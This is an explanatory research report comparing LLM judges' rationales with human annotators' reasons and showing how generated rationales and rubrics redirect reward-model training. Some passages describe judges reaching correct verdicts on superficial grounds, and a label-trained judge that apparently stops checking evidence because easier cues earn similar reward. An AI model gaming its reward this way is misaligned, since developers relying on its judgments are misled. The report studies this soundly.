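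Annotators may change their criteria without improving their judgment. If the new criterion concerns facts, developers can check whether the responses it favours contain fewer errors. If it concerns tone or style, there may be no independent standard, and developers have to decide whether the rubric should represent people's earlier preferences or their current ones.

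## How often generated reasons disagree with human reasons

Suppose an annotator prefers Response A because Response B gives the wrong date. A judge model that compares the same two responses can agree or disagree with the annotator's choice, and separately with the reason for it:

| | Gives the annotator's reason | Gives a different reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Picks A** | "B has the wrong date, so A" | "A has clearer headings, so A" |
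| **Picks B** | "B has the wrong date but covers more, so B" | "B is friendlier, so B" |

Label accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the labelled winner, counts everything in the top row, regardless of column. Two studies have tried to measure the difference between the columns, and their results look contradictory. Lai and colleagues, in R-Align, found that the best judge gave matching reasons for 94% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used pairs from the same dataset and found that no judge recovered more than about 40% of the annotators' reasons.

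### Right verdicts with mismatched reasons

Besides label accuracy, Lai and colleagues use two measures:

- Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale does not match the reference rationale.
- The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the verdict is correct and the rationale matches.

It follows that:

fidelity = label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B had a label accuracy of 74.1% and a spurious correctness of 40.0%, so its fidelity was 0.741 × 0.600, or 44.5%. Out of 1,000 pairs, that means about 445 correct verdicts with a matching reason, 296 correct verdicts with a mismatched reason and 259 wrong verdicts. Lai and colleagues didn't compare the reasons behind wrong verdicts, so their measures don't show how many of those had a matching reason.

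Gemini 3 Pro grades each rationale as either matching the reference or not, with no partial credit. It picks out the decisive factors in the reference and checks whether the judge explicitly named them. Under its instructions, a vague comment such as "A is more detailed than B" fails if the reference identifies a specific problem. A rationale also fails if it misses a key error or invents a fault.

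The table shows some of the results, in percent. Besides HelpSteer3, the team used RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, two collections of labelled pairs without written human reasons.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 spurious correctness | HelpSteer3 fidelity | RewardBench 2 spurious correctness | PPE spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
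| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 61.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

Across models and datasets, spurious correctness ranged from 1.6% to 62.4%. Judges with similar accuracy can differ widely in spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, these seven judges were within six points of each other in accuracy but more than 53 points apart in spurious correctness. RRM-32B, which its developers trained specifically to judge responses, was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-14B, but its reasons failed to match the reference far more often. Lai and colleagues also got very different results when they used the two to train another model.

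Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger models have lower rates of spurious correctness, and that reasoning at length before answering also lowers the rate. Most of their comparisons support this, including the one between the two versions of GPT-5. But the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher rate than the chat version on all three datasets, including 29.5% against 24.9% on HelpSteer3.

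### The share of human reasons a judge recovers

Wang and colleagues use GPT-5 to turn the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments on each pair into a single list of separate points, merging duplicates and dropping remarks that are vague or contradict each other. Their benchmark, HelpSteer3-Atomic, has 1,000 pairs, split equally between code, general conversation, science and technical subjects, and languages other than English. Each pair has three to seven of these points, with an average of 4.37.

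The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance, and then gives its verdict. Another model scores how fully each of these reasons expresses each human point, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A reason can count towards only one human point, so that a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several. If S is the highest total score that any such one-to-one matching gives, then:

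rationale consistency = the average, over all pairs, of S / (number of human points)

In one example, a user wanted a story about characters from the manga *Naruto*. One response confusingly gave a dragon the same name as a character, Hinata, which was one of the three points on the annotators' list. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that the response "has a Hinata dragon", without explaining the problem. It earned 0.25 for that point and nothing for the other two, so its score on the pair was 0.25 / 3 ≈ 0.08.

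Another example shows how far apart two judges with the same verdict can be. A user asked for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". The annotators preferred Response B, and their list had four points:

| Annotators' point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product name, "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads | Missed | Missed |
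| A's ads are longer than 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| **Score** | **0 / 4** | **3 / 4** |

Both judges, which are OpenAI models, picked B. The smaller one, o3-mini, praised B's emojis and clear labels, and noted that B describes its ads as "Under 100 Characters". It didn't check the length of A's ads, the first of which is about 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without.

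Across the benchmark, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their accuracy was similar. The highest consistency among the 19 models was only about 0.4. Wang and colleagues call high accuracy with low rationale consistency "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its real goals during training. Their results don't show that kind of deception, since a judge that praises emojis may just be judging superficially.

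### How the same rationale gets two different scores

Gemini 3 Pro was in both studies, and its results differ partly because the researchers counted matches differently. Suppose a judge picks B in the advertising example and mentions only the missing product name and the excessive length. If the reference treats the missing name as decisive, Lai and colleagues' method could count this as a match, while Wang and colleagues' method would give it 2 / 4 = 0.5. A judge that did this on every pair would have a spurious correctness of 0% and a rationale consistency of 0.5.

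The studies also differ in which verdicts they count. Spurious correctness excludes pairs where the judge picked the wrong winner, while rationale consistency averages over all pairs. Judges probably recover fewer of the points humans made when they disagree with the label, which would lower the rationale consistency average.

These differences could explain much, but not necessarily all, of the gap, because the studies also used different references. Wang and colleagues used points that people had written and GPT-5 had edited, while Lai and colleagues used complete rationales written by Gemini 3 Pro.

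### The problem of who wrote the reference

The reference rationales for RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference are label-conditioned, meaning that Gemini was given the label and wrote a rationale for it. If the two responses in a pair had no important difference, Gemini was instructed to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justify the label.

For HelpSteer3, Gemini had the annotators' comments to combine and was told to treat their findings as true. When annotators disagreed, it was told to favour those who pointed out objective errors over those who expressed a preference about tone or style. Suppose three people choose Response A, two for its warmth and one because Response B has a factual error. The reference could give the error as the main reason, and a judge that mentioned only warmth would then count as spuriously correct, even though it agreed with most of the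 annotators.

Gemini also decided which rationales matched, and it had the lowest spurious correctness on all three datasets. This would be expected if Gemini tends to pick out the same features whether it is writing a reference or judging a pair. The same tendency could also explain why Gemini's rate was 3.5 times as high on HelpSteer3 (5.6%), where human comments constrained the references, as on PPE-Preference (1.6%), where they didn't. No other model's rate on HelpSteer3 was more than 1.7 times its rate on PPE-Preference.

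This pattern doesn't prove that Gemini had an unfair advantage, since it may be better than the other models at finding important differences. The datasets also differ in difficulty. Gemini's rate on HelpSteer3 was 3.3 times its rate on RewardBench 2, but the ratio for GPT-5 with thinking was 3.4, even though GPT-5 didn't write the references. A better test would have GPT-5 write the references and judge the matches. If GPT-5 then had the lowest rate, the choice of reference writer would clearly matter.

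Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's matching against human judgment. They took 53 HelpSteer3 pairs on which Qwen3-14B had picked the right winner and asked people whether Qwen's rationale matched the reference. Gemini's answers had an F1 score of 0.90 against the human answers, where 1 would be perfect. If 60% of the rationales really matched, calling every one a match would score 0.75. The result is reasonable evidence that Gemini can compare two rationales. However, Gemini had written the references, so the check doesn't show that they contained the annotators' reasons. It also doesn't show that Gemini was fair when judging its own rationales, because the people judged only Qwen's.

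Lai and colleagues also respond to the objection that a pair can have several valid explanations. They point out that other strong models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have low spurious correctness. In their view, this convergence shows that the reasons behind good preference data are objective enough to use as a reference.

The convergence makes it less likely that the references reflect only Gemini's habits, since GPT-5 comes from another company. But models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judge models with human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the five best judges averaged 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with the annotators. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. These figures are for verdicts, but models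 could also share reasons that differ from people's.

### Valid reasons that nobody wrote down

Human-written reasons provide a reference that no model invented, but annotators don't write down every valid reason. If a judge names a real fault that no annotator mentioned, it gets no credit for that fault, which still takes up one of the places on its list.

Rationale consistency can be much lower when a judge and the annotators pick different real faults. Suppose two responses have 12 real faults between them and the annotators wrote down four. A judge that lists five of the 12 at random has a 5/12 chance of including each fault the annotators wrote down. Its average rationale consistency will be about 0.42, even though everything it wrote is true. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are wrong.

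The advertising example may be a case of this. The annotators took "count limit 100" to mean 100 characters. A judge could reasonably read it as 100 words, and all four of A's ads together are shorter than that. That judge would be right not to object to A's length but would still lose the point.

GPT-5's editing also changes what counts as a human reason. It is instructed to keep only problems and errors, so it would drop praise for a response's warmth unless an annotator had also criticised the other response for being cold. The lists also include faults in the winning response. For example, the annotators noticed that B failed to mention playing in advance, but that can't be why they preferred B.

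A further difficulty is that nobody has reported how well people would score. The lists combine comments from several annotators, and each may have noticed only some of the points. In one example, a user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted that Margaret Thatcher hypnotized him. One response suggested that Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers, may have called himself "mesmerized" by her. The final list had three points against this response:

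1. It gave no evidence for the "mesmerized" remark.
2. It didn't directly deny the hypnosis claim.
3. It included an irrelevant discussion of metaphors.

One of the three annotators mentioned only the lack of evidence, so that person's comment would score about 0.33 against a list it helped to create. GPT-5 recovered all three points for this pair. Researchers could calculate a human baseline by leaving out one annotator at a time and scoring that person's reasons against a list made from the others' comments. The best models would already be as close to the group as a typical annotator if people averaged 0.4, but far behind if people averaged 0.8.

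Wang and colleagues mostly checked whether the measurement is stable. They inspected 93 of the lists by hand and found them faithful to the original comments. When they replaced the matching model, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, the scores barely changed (R² = 0.983). They also built a second benchmark of 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators. The models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first place. These checks support using rationale consistency to compare judges, but they don't establish how high a good judge should score.

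*Judging the Justification* adds that a rationale can match a reference and still be unsound. A judge might correctly say, as the annotator did, that Response B has the wrong date, but then give another wrong date as the correction. The paper proposes checking instead whether a rationale's claims are true, cover the important issues and support the verdict. This doesn't need a reference rationale, but a language model still decides which issues are important.

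### Newer measurements

Both studies first appeared in February 2026, and in July Wang and colleagues published theirs at ACL, a conference on language processing. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current model judges. Later papers report some newer figures, but none repeats either study with the latest models.

In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 pairs where the annotators agreed. The rate was 27.6% for a judge that had only received instructions on how to compare the responses, and 4.6% for the judge they had trained to find the same differences as the reference.

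It is even harder here to rule out that the result depends on which model wrote the references, because Qwen3.7-Max wrote them, another Qwen model wrote the training examples, and the trained judge is a small Qwen model. Chen and colleagues conclude that their judge better recovers the differences "humans actually use", but it may have learned how Qwen models describe differences.

Their format also restricts which reasons a judge can give. The judge must treat length, style and decorative formatting as unimportant unless the user asked for them or the responses are otherwise identical. This may be a sensible rule for judging quality, but HelpSteer3 annotators often mentioned length or detail. If an annotator chose a response because it was shorter, a judge following the rule will usually have to give another reason.

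*Judging the Justification* reports newer results on HelpSteer3-Atomic, where a small judge scored 0.206 before training and 0.262 afterwards. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier figure of 0.4 because they use average precision, which also depends on the order of the reasons. Suppose there are four human reasons, and a judge's first and fourth reasons each match a different one. Its rationale consistency is 2/4 = 0.5. To calculate average precision, take the fraction of the judge's reasons that match up to and including each match, add these fractions, and divide by the number of human reasons, which gives (1/1 + 2/4) / 4 = 0.375.

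PRIMEAPE, which Mikhailov and colleagues published in November 2026, is the most useful of the newer studies for comparing models with people. It has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. The study uses these reasons as its references.

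To compare the reasons, Mikhailov and colleagues used a model that estimates whether one text implies, contradicts or has no bearing on another. They report three averages for each judge, excluding Yoruba because this method worked poorly for it:

| Measure | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| How far the judge's rationale implies the annotator's sentences (coverage) | 22.5% | 39.3% |
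| How far the annotator's rationale implies the judge's sentences (support) | 13.1% | 22.6% |
| How far the annotator's rationale contradicts the judge's sentences | 6.6% | 12.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest coverage, while GPT-5 scored 30.8%. Support and contradiction were both low, which suggests that the judges mostly made points the annotators hadn't mentioned, and contradicted them much less often. When the judges assessed each criterion separately, their rationales were twice as long, but average coverage rose only from 29.4% to 31.1%, and support fell from 22.5% to 12.7%.

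PRIMEAPE also includes results for wrong verdicts, which spurious correctness excludes. Coverage was 36% to 39% when the judge agreed with the annotator's choice and 21% to 23% when it didn't. Judges that disagreed recovered more than half as much of the human reasoning as those that agreed. Some of them may have noticed the same faults as the annotator but given them less weight.

These percentages are rough. Mikhailov and colleagues didn't check the coverage, support or contradiction scores against human judgments, and they acknowledge that annotators may have left out valid reasons. Only one annotator labelled each pair, although someone else reviewed the work. Ties made up 94.6% of the safety judgments and 72.4% of the truthfulness judgments, so many of the human reasons explain why neither response was better. Most of the 12 judges are models from 2024 and 2025, so there is no comparable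 measurement of the newest judges against human-written reasons.

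## How training on rationales redirects what is learned

Training a model on generated reasons that differ from the annotators' can change what it learns, even though every label stays the same. The method that Just and colleagues posted in 2024 is a clear case because it adds a single rationale term to a standard training formula.

### Adding the reason to the loss

The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO calculates the reward for a response y to a prompt x from the chatbot's own probabilities:

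reward(y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot writes y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a copy frozen before this training, and β is a scaling constant. A response has a positive reward if training has made it more likely. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns two rewards into a probability, as it does for an ordinary reward model.

Just and colleagues treat the label and the rationale as a joint event and split its probability in two:

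p(preference, rationale | x) = p(preference | x) · p(rationale | x, preference)

DPO already supplies the first factor. For the second, they use the probability that the chatbot writes the rationale when asked why the winner won. Taking logarithms and giving the rationale a weight γ produces the loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(reward(winner) − reward(loser)) − γ · log π(rationale | x, preference)

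The second term takes the label as given. It falls as the chatbot becomes more likely to reproduce the generator's text, even if the label is wrong and the text justifies the wrong winner. But both terms adjust the same parameters, so learning to write "because it is concise" could also make the chatbot's own answers more concise.

The second term can also be much larger than the first. At the start of training, the chatbot and its frozen copy are identical, so the first term is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for every pair. As the formula is written, the second term adds up the loss on every token of the rationale. If the chatbot gives each token of a 50-token rationale a probability of 0.5, the total is about 35, and the main experiments' γ of 2 doubles it to 69. Much of the second term trains the chatbot on the rationale's wording, so the ratio of the two terms doesn't measure how strongly rationales affect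 preferences.

### Which weights win

In the earlier example, the labels determined only the sum of w1, the weight on accuracy, and w2, the weight on brevity. A penalty on large weights split that sum equally between them.

Now suppose that every rationale cites brevity. To connect reasons with weights, assume that the model is more likely to cite whichever criterion it weighs more heavily, and cites brevity with probability σ(w2 − w1). The loss becomes:

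loss = −log σ(w1 + w2) − γ · log σ(w2 − w1) + 0.06 · (w1² + w2²)

The labels affect only the sum of the weights and the rationales affect only the difference, so nothing in the labels resists the shift towards brevity. These weights give the lowest loss:

| γ | Weights (accuracy, brevity) | Probability for the winner of a training pair | Probability for an accurate but long response over an inaccurate but short one |
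|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | (0.24, 1.76) | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | (−0.26, 2.26) | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The weights in all four rows fit the labels equally well. Accuracy has zero weight when γ is 1 and a slightly negative weight when γ is 2. If the rationales had cited accuracy instead, the two weights in each row would be swapped.

Having a few labels that are more informative doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the winner is accurate but long, and the rationales for those pairs correctly cite accuracy. A model trained on labels alone would give an accurate but long response a 0.64 chance of beating an inaccurate but short one. Adding rationales with a γ of 1 would lower that chance to 0.24.

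This result assumes that the reasons a model writes are connected to the criteria it applies. A real chatbot could learn to cite brevity as the reason for other people's choices while still writing long answers itself.

### Same preferences, different reasons

In one experiment, the connection held. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) first trained two copies of a small language model on documents explaining a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preference to affordability, and the other's to a liking for American culture. Both copies then trained on exactly the same cheese preferences.

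The first copy went on to prefer more affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. Training on the documents alone, without the cheese preferences, had less effect, so the explanations changed what the models learned from the preferences. The explanations came in separate documents rather than as a rationale for each choice, but they resolved the same kind of ambiguity.

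Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use stated reasons to train robots. In their example, an annotator always prefers the robot arm to pick up a large red box over a small blue one, so the labels alone don't show whether the preference is based on size or colour. The annotator's reason, "because it picks up the large box", shows that it is based on size.

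Their method converts the reason into a direction in the space of numbers that the reward model uses to represent the robot's movements. It splits each movement's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the preference and, in one version of the method, pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both movements' rewards. When the accidental correlations changed, the resulting reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those trained by other methods.

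This shows how useful a correct reason can be. But the method doesn't check the reason, so if the model generated "because it picks up the red box", the reward model would presumably learn to score red higher.

### Damaged rationales

Just and colleagues tested their method on 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated the rationales and was then trained on them. GPT-4o compared the trained model's responses with those of the same model trained by ordinary DPO. With enough training pairs, the model trained on rationales won more than 60% of the comparisons on both datasets.

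The researchers then shuffled the Orca rationales so that each pair had a rationale written for a different pair. The model trained on these won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the original rationales. When they instead reversed each rationale's meaning, the resulting model won 10% and lost 87%.

The rationales therefore had a very large effect on what the models learned. But the experiment compared the damaged rationales only with the originals, so the results don't show whether bad rationales are worse than none.

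Just and colleagues also compared general rationales with detailed ones that referred to specifics in the prompt and responses. Models learned faster from the general ones. The researchers suggest this is because qualities like clarity, conciseness and directness recur across many response pairs. If so, a model will also learn a criterion the generator uses often more easily than a fault that occurs in only one response.

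For one Orca pair about hormones and the kidneys, the same Mistral model wrote a general and a detailed rationale for the same label, and the two contradict each other. In the general rationale, the winner is better because it answers directly, while the loser "goes into excessive detail". In the detailed one, the winner is better because it explains the hormones in detail, while the loser doesn't name them. At least one rationale misdescribes the responses, but training would reward the chatbot for reproducing either.

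### A taste for brevity or a cure for rambling?

The clearest change was in length. The table compares the average length of the winning responses in each dataset with that of the trained models' answers. Just and colleagues give the length of the winning responses in characters but state no unit for the models' answers, so the comparison is valid only if those are also in characters.

| Dataset | Winning responses in the data | Answers after ordinary DPO | Answers after training with rationales |
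|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 2,021 | 364 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 2,066 | 1,299 |

On UltraFeedback, training on rationales seems to have corrected a length bias. Ordinary DPO produced answers far longer than the winning responses, and adding rationales brought the average length down to almost exactly that of the winning responses.

On Orca, ordinary DPO also needed some correction, because it produced long answers even though the winning responses were usually the shorter ones. But training with rationales cut the average answer to less than half the length of the winning responses. The model seems to have learned to prefer answers much shorter than those in the examples.

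The change looks less harmful on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was slightly higher with rationales than with ordinary DPO, at 35.7% against 34.9% for the Orca models and 33.1% against 31.5% for the UltraFeedback models. But TriviaQA doesn't test whether a 364-character answer leaves out something a user needed.

The drop in length was also much smaller on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. Both models tested there had average lengths between 1,627 and 1,899 in their original form, after DPO on Orca, and after DPO with rationales.

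The win rates are harder to interpret, because GPT-4o was asked which response was more "helpful, harmless, and concise". A model that had learned only to be brief would have had an advantage. But the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval also rose, so brevity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

### Whose preferences were these?

Models, not people, labelled both datasets. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains. The paired version matches the highest-scoring response with one of the other three, chosen at random. Conciseness was not one of the criteria, so a rationale that cites it may be using a criterion GPT-4 didn't apply.

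In Orca, the response from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 is assumed to be better without anyone comparing the two responses, according to *Clean an existing preference dataset* by Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools. When Argilla had GPT-4 Turbo rate all 12,859 pairs, its ratings reversed about 2,000 labels and produced about 4,000 ties. Just and colleagues used the original labels, so their generator must have explained thousands of preferences that GPT-4 Turbo's ratings don't support.

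The experiments are therefore good evidence that rationales can redirect training, but they can't show that the rationales moved a model away from human reasons. To test that, researchers would need to repeat the experiments on a dataset like HelpSteer3, training one model on the annotators' justifications and another on generated rationales for the same labels.

### What the theorem requires

Just and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that rationales reduce the amount of data a model needs. It uses entropy, written H, which is the average number of bits needed to specify something uncertain. Let Z be the label, R the rationale, S the prompt with its two responses, and θ the trained model. The theorem has three conditions:

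- H(Z|R) is small, so someone who reads the rationale can almost always tell which response won.
- H(R|Z) is at most a small number η, so someone who knows the label can almost predict the rationale.
- I(θ; S|Z,R) is at most a small number δ, so the model learns little from the prompt and responses beyond what the label and rationale already contain.

The theorem limits the generalization error, which is the gap between a model's loss on its training pairs and on new ones. With n pairs and a constant c that depends on how much the loss varies, the limits are:

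with rationales: √(c · (I(θ;Z) + δ + η) / n)

without rationales: √(c · (I(θ;Z) + I(θ;S|Z)) / n)

I(θ;Z), the information the model has absorbed about the labels, should be similar with or without rationales. Rationales therefore lower the limit if δ + η is smaller than I(θ;S|Z), the information that a model trained only on labels absorbs about the prompts and responses. Lowering the limit doesn't guarantee a lower error, but it gives some reason to expect one.

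None of the conditions concerns why anyone chose the winner. The rationale "Response A is better" satisfies the first two with both entropies at zero, although it only leaks the label. Rationales that always call the winner more accurate, or always call it shorter, do equally well.

The second condition is also very restrictive. A label carries at most one bit, so a rationale that meets the condition carries at most 1 + η bits. If a generator chose among just 1,000 equally likely explanations for each label, H(R|Z) would be about 10 bits. A rationale that names a wrong date in one pair and a missing step in another is useful because the label doesn't predict it. Only rationales that add almost nothing to the label meet the condition, but people usually collect rationales because they add a lot.

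The theorem also does not match the training method. It covers a model that reads the rationale and predicts the label, but the model is trained to write the rationale when given the label.

The theorem can't explain the experiment with reversed rationales either. If each rationale has one reversed version, reversing them all leaves the first two entropies unchanged, because a reader could still infer the label by undoing the reversal. Entropy doesn't measure the meaning of the rationales, which clearly affected the trained models.

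A second theorem measures how much a rationale reveals about the label. It reduces each rationale to a single bit, which records the response the rationale supports. By this measure, rationales are most informative if they always support the labelled winner. A generator that is given the label can achieve this almost automatically, whatever criteria it cites.

### Rubrics that help or mislead a judge

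Rubrics can also change a verdict without any training, when a developer gives them to a judge. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measure this by comparing the judge's probabilities with and without the rubric. For a labelled pair, they calculate a margin:

m = log p(labelled winner) − log p(other response)

Suppose that without a rubric the judge gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.6, so m is 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 increases m to 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 0.3 reduces m to −0.85 and counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 counts as neither, because the judge still picks the winner but with less confidence. Unlike an ordinary consistency filter, this test compares the judge's preference with and without the rubric.

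The researchers had two small models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, write 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and judge the pairs with them. For 4,903 pairs with Tulu and 4,648 with Qwen, the model wrote at least one helpful rubric, which led it to the labelled winner, and at least one misleading rubric, which led it to the loser. The labels are again GPT-4's, so a helpful rubric moves the model towards GPT-4's choice and not necessarily a person's.

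Kawabata and Sugawara then trained both models as judges and tested them on 300 difficult pairs in which the worse response had the more attractive style. GPT-5 rated the quality of the rubrics. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the right response:

| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random self-written | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Rated good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
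| Rated bad | 39.6 | 49.3 |

The random rubrics made little difference on average, but good ones helped about as much as bad ones hurt. Some of this difference comes from how the rubrics were rated, because GPT-5 scored them partly on how well they distinguished the right response from the wrong one.

To fix this, the researchers trained a rubric writer on the helpful and misleading examples, along with a critical judge that first decides whether a rubric is helpful. If the judge finds the rubric misleading, it ignores the rubric and judges the pair again. On four benchmarks, this system averaged 58.3% with Tulu and 78.5% with Qwen, compared with 55.0% and 74.7% for judges without rubrics. The system uses about 2.5 times as much text per judgment, but on one benchmark it still led by two to three points when the judges without rubrics had the same computing budget.

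The critical judge is most useful when many rubrics are bad. As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the critical judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. Tulu's critical judge was slightly worse than its ordinary one when 90% of the rubrics were good, apparently because it rejected some useful rubrics.

The critical judge, like a consistency filter, has learned to check only whether a rubric leads to the labelled winner. It is therefore better at catching rubrics that lead to the wrong verdict than rubrics that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

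### When a model explains before it chooses

A judge's own rationale can also change its verdict. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three models answer survey questions in the role of American residents. The questions asked whether they would support an affordable-housing project an eighth of a mile or two miles from their home. The models gave only a choice, a choice followed by a reason, or a reason followed by a choice. The table shows how often the answers in the last two formats differed from the choice-only answers, out of 360 comparisons each:

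| Model | Choice, then reason | Reason, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Giving the reason first changed a fifth to over a third of the answers, but the reasons didn't cause all of these changes, because the models' answers also vary from run to run. The middle column gives a rough idea of this variation, since a reason written after a choice can't have influenced that choice. Normal variation could account for most of Phi's changes but hardly any of Gemma's.

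Reasons that came first also mentioned distance more often, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. Qwen's and Gemma's answers became less supportive of the housing on average. This resembles the poster experiment, in which giving reasons changed what students chose. But Cai and colleagues didn't test whether mentioning distance changed the models' answers.

Explanations may be more useful when a judge compares two responses than when the subject is attitudes to housing, which have no correct answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without first writing an explanation.

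Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found a more limited benefit. They compared the verdict that small judge models favoured at the first token with their verdict after writing freely. The accuracy of the two verdicts differed by more than one percentage point in only three of ten test conditions. When a judge naturally began with a verdict, the text that followed supported the other response in at most 5.5% of cases.

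The difference was much larger on 924 pairs where the judge wouldn't naturally have begun with a verdict. When the researchers took a verdict from its first token anyway, swapping the order of the responses changed the winner on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% after the judge had written its reasoning. Writing the reasoning first made the judge depend less on the order of the responses, but its accuracy on these pairs was close to chance either way.

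When a developer compares a generative reward model with people, it matters whether each gives reasons before or after choosing. HelpSteer3's annotators scored each pair of responses before justifying the score, while a generative reward model writes its rationale first. A developer could test the model in both orders on the same human-labelled pairs, running each order several times to measure normal variation. If the model agrees with people less often when it writes the rationale first, the rationales may be leading it away from the human choices.

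## Rewarding a judge for giving the right reasons

Developers usually reward a generative reward model only for picking the response the annotators preferred. Wang and colleagues explain in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that training reinforces the judgments of a pair that earn above-average rewards, and gives every token in a judgment the same credit. Suppose the model writes eight judgments of a pair, and four pick the labelled winner. One of those four points out a wrong date in the losing response, and the other three praise the winner's headings. All four earn the same reward, so praise for headings gets three times as much reinforcement as finding the error.

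### What happens to the reasons

Training a judge on labels alone can make its reasons worse while its verdicts improve. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues found that such training lowered the average share of the annotators' separate reasons that a judge recovers, which they call rationale consistency, from 0.251 to 0.211. The share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. The researchers think the judge stopped checking evidence because easier cues earned almost the same reward.

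Lai and colleagues found a similar change in a 14-billion-parameter judge. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, while its spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts with a mismatched rationale, rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. For every 1,000 pairs, the judge gave 14 more correct verdicts, but 44 fewer correct verdicts had a matching rationale. This decline isn't inevitable, since spurious correctness in their 8-billion-parameter judge fell slightly on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, and rose by only one or two points on the other two benchmarks.

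Rewarding a judge for matching human critiques, as well as for its labels, also changes the wording of its rationales. In the natural-language-feedback study, a judge trained this way used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while a judge rewarded only for its labels used 1,633. The label-only judge relied more on words like "comprehensive" and "clear", and less on words like "incorrect" and "unusable".

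### Two rewards that include the reasons

R-Align, the method Lai and colleagues propose, gives credit only when both parts of the judgment are right:

reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label and the rationale matches the reference rationale, otherwise 0

Gemini 3 Pro would be too expensive to check every rationale during training, so an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks them instead. Its decisions agreed fairly well with Gemini's, with F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.91 on the three benchmarks.

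The reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* allows partial credit for the reasons:

reward = V · AP

V is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not. AP is the average precision of the judge's list of reasons, which is higher when more of them match human reasons and when the matches come earlier. If people gave four reasons and the judge matches two of them, the reward for a correct verdict is 0.375 when the matches are first and fourth on its list, and 0.5 when they are first and second.

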